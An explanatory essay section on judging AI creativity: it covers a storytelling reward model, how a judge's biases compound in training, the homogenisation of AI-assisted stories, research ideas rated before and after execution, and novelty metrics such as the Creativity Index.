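A judge's errors do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Li and colleagues' storytelling reward model shows how a judge's preferences can carry through several stages.

Screenwriters first chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote reasons for its own choices, and the team kept about 1,400 examples where it agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which story was shown first. The team fine-tuned the reward model on these examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the remaining human judgements and on extra pairs where several leading language models agreed, so its preferences came partly from other models. Reinforcement learning raised its agreement with the screenwriters from 63.1% to 68.3%.

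The team then used the reward model to train a story model with GRPO. For each prompt, the program picked one of the story model's stories at random as a reference. Every other story got a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if it did not. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained model's stories in 59.1% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%. A reward model can evidently improve a model's writing even if its choices differ from experts' on nearly a third of pairs.

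The judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference builds up and can do lasting damage. Suppose readers like plain and ornate stories equally, but the judge picks the ornate one in 60% of mixed pairs. Ornate stories then score 0.2 higher on average, however common they become. Under the equation that Liu and colleagues used for image models, a model that starts with an even mix would produce 98% ornate stories by t = 20. A strong enough KL penalty would stop the shift earlier.

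Developers can't tell from an agreement rate of 68% which kind of mistake a judge makes. They could test it on pairs that people rate equally but that differ in one respect, such as length or ornament. They could also measure how often two screenwriters agree with each other. If the screenwriters agree on 70% of pairs, the judge is close to the limit set by their own disagreement, but if they agree on 90%, it still fails to capture much of what they agree on.

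*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* raises the broader objection that preference training usually predicts what is popular and treats disagreement between people as noise, which pushes models towards average tastes. Li and colleagues' win rates can't be used to rebut this objection because they compare only two stories at a time, so a model could win most comparisons with the same kind of story.

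### Better stories that are more alike

AI help can raise the value of individual works while reducing the variety among them. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Readers rated stories from the last group 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who worked alone. Less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

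Both results can be true because a reader who rates one story doesn't see how many others share its plot. Suppose ten people write alone and produce ten different stories, each worth 5 out of 10. With AI help, each story is worth 6, but the ten stories have only four different plots. Someone who reads one story is better off, while an editor who wants ten different stories is worse off. The experiment tested ideas from one model, so a source that gave each writer a different kind of idea might make the stories less similar.

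People working alone seem less prone than models to producing similar stories. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which plot elements recurred across a model's stories, while people rarely recreated one another's plots.

*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* suggests several automatic tests. In one, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, and repeats the process until two stories in a row are the same. A model with a few favourite plots should reach that point quickly. The test doesn't measure whether the stories are good, though, and a model could avoid repetition by writing careless summaries.

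### Research ideas before and after the work is done

Unlike a story, a research idea is still only a plan when someone rates it. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared ideas from natural language processing researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the AI ideas as more novel. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on a topic were distinct.

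The same researchers then tested whether those ratings would change once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours on one and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers rated these papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their original advantage, and on several measures the human ideas scored higher.

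Carrying out an idea reveals whether it works and whether the proposed experiment makes sense. The result also depends on the skill of the person doing the work, although random assignment makes skill alone an unlikely explanation for the larger fall for AI ideas. The study covered one field and a model from 2024, so it can't show how good current models' ideas are. But it gives a strong reason not to treat ratings of a proposal as proof of its value or use them as the only reward in training.

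### Matching the evidence to the claim

People who call an output creative may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| New to the model | Distance from many of its usual answers, as in creative priming | Whether others have had the idea |
| New to readers | Blind ratings by people who know the genre | Whether an older work contains it |
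| New to history | A search of earlier work, checked by specialists | Whether it is any good |
| Useful | Running the program, testing the theory or carrying out the idea | Whether it is new |

For fiction, the closest thing to a test of usefulness is whether careful readers value the work and choose to read more like it. Ordinary readers' ratings can support a claim about popularity, but experts are better able to recognise a technique that is new to the field.

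Historical novelty is the hardest kind to establish. The Creativity Index looks for exact matches between a text and a huge collection of web pages. For a given length L, it calculates the share of words outside any matching run of at least L words, then combines the shares for several values of L. If a 100-word passage contains one matching run of eight words and no other match, the share is 92% for values of L from 5 to 8 and 100% for higher values.

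This index measures new wording better than new ideas. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it was higher for human plots than for AI plots (0.72 and 0.53), but almost the same for unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems (0.76 and 0.75). In Tutone and colleagues' study, its correlation with people's ratings of creativity was only 0.07. A paraphrase of a famous plot could get a perfect score. Specialists can recognise such a plot, but they can't prove that an idea is new just because they haven't found an earlier example.
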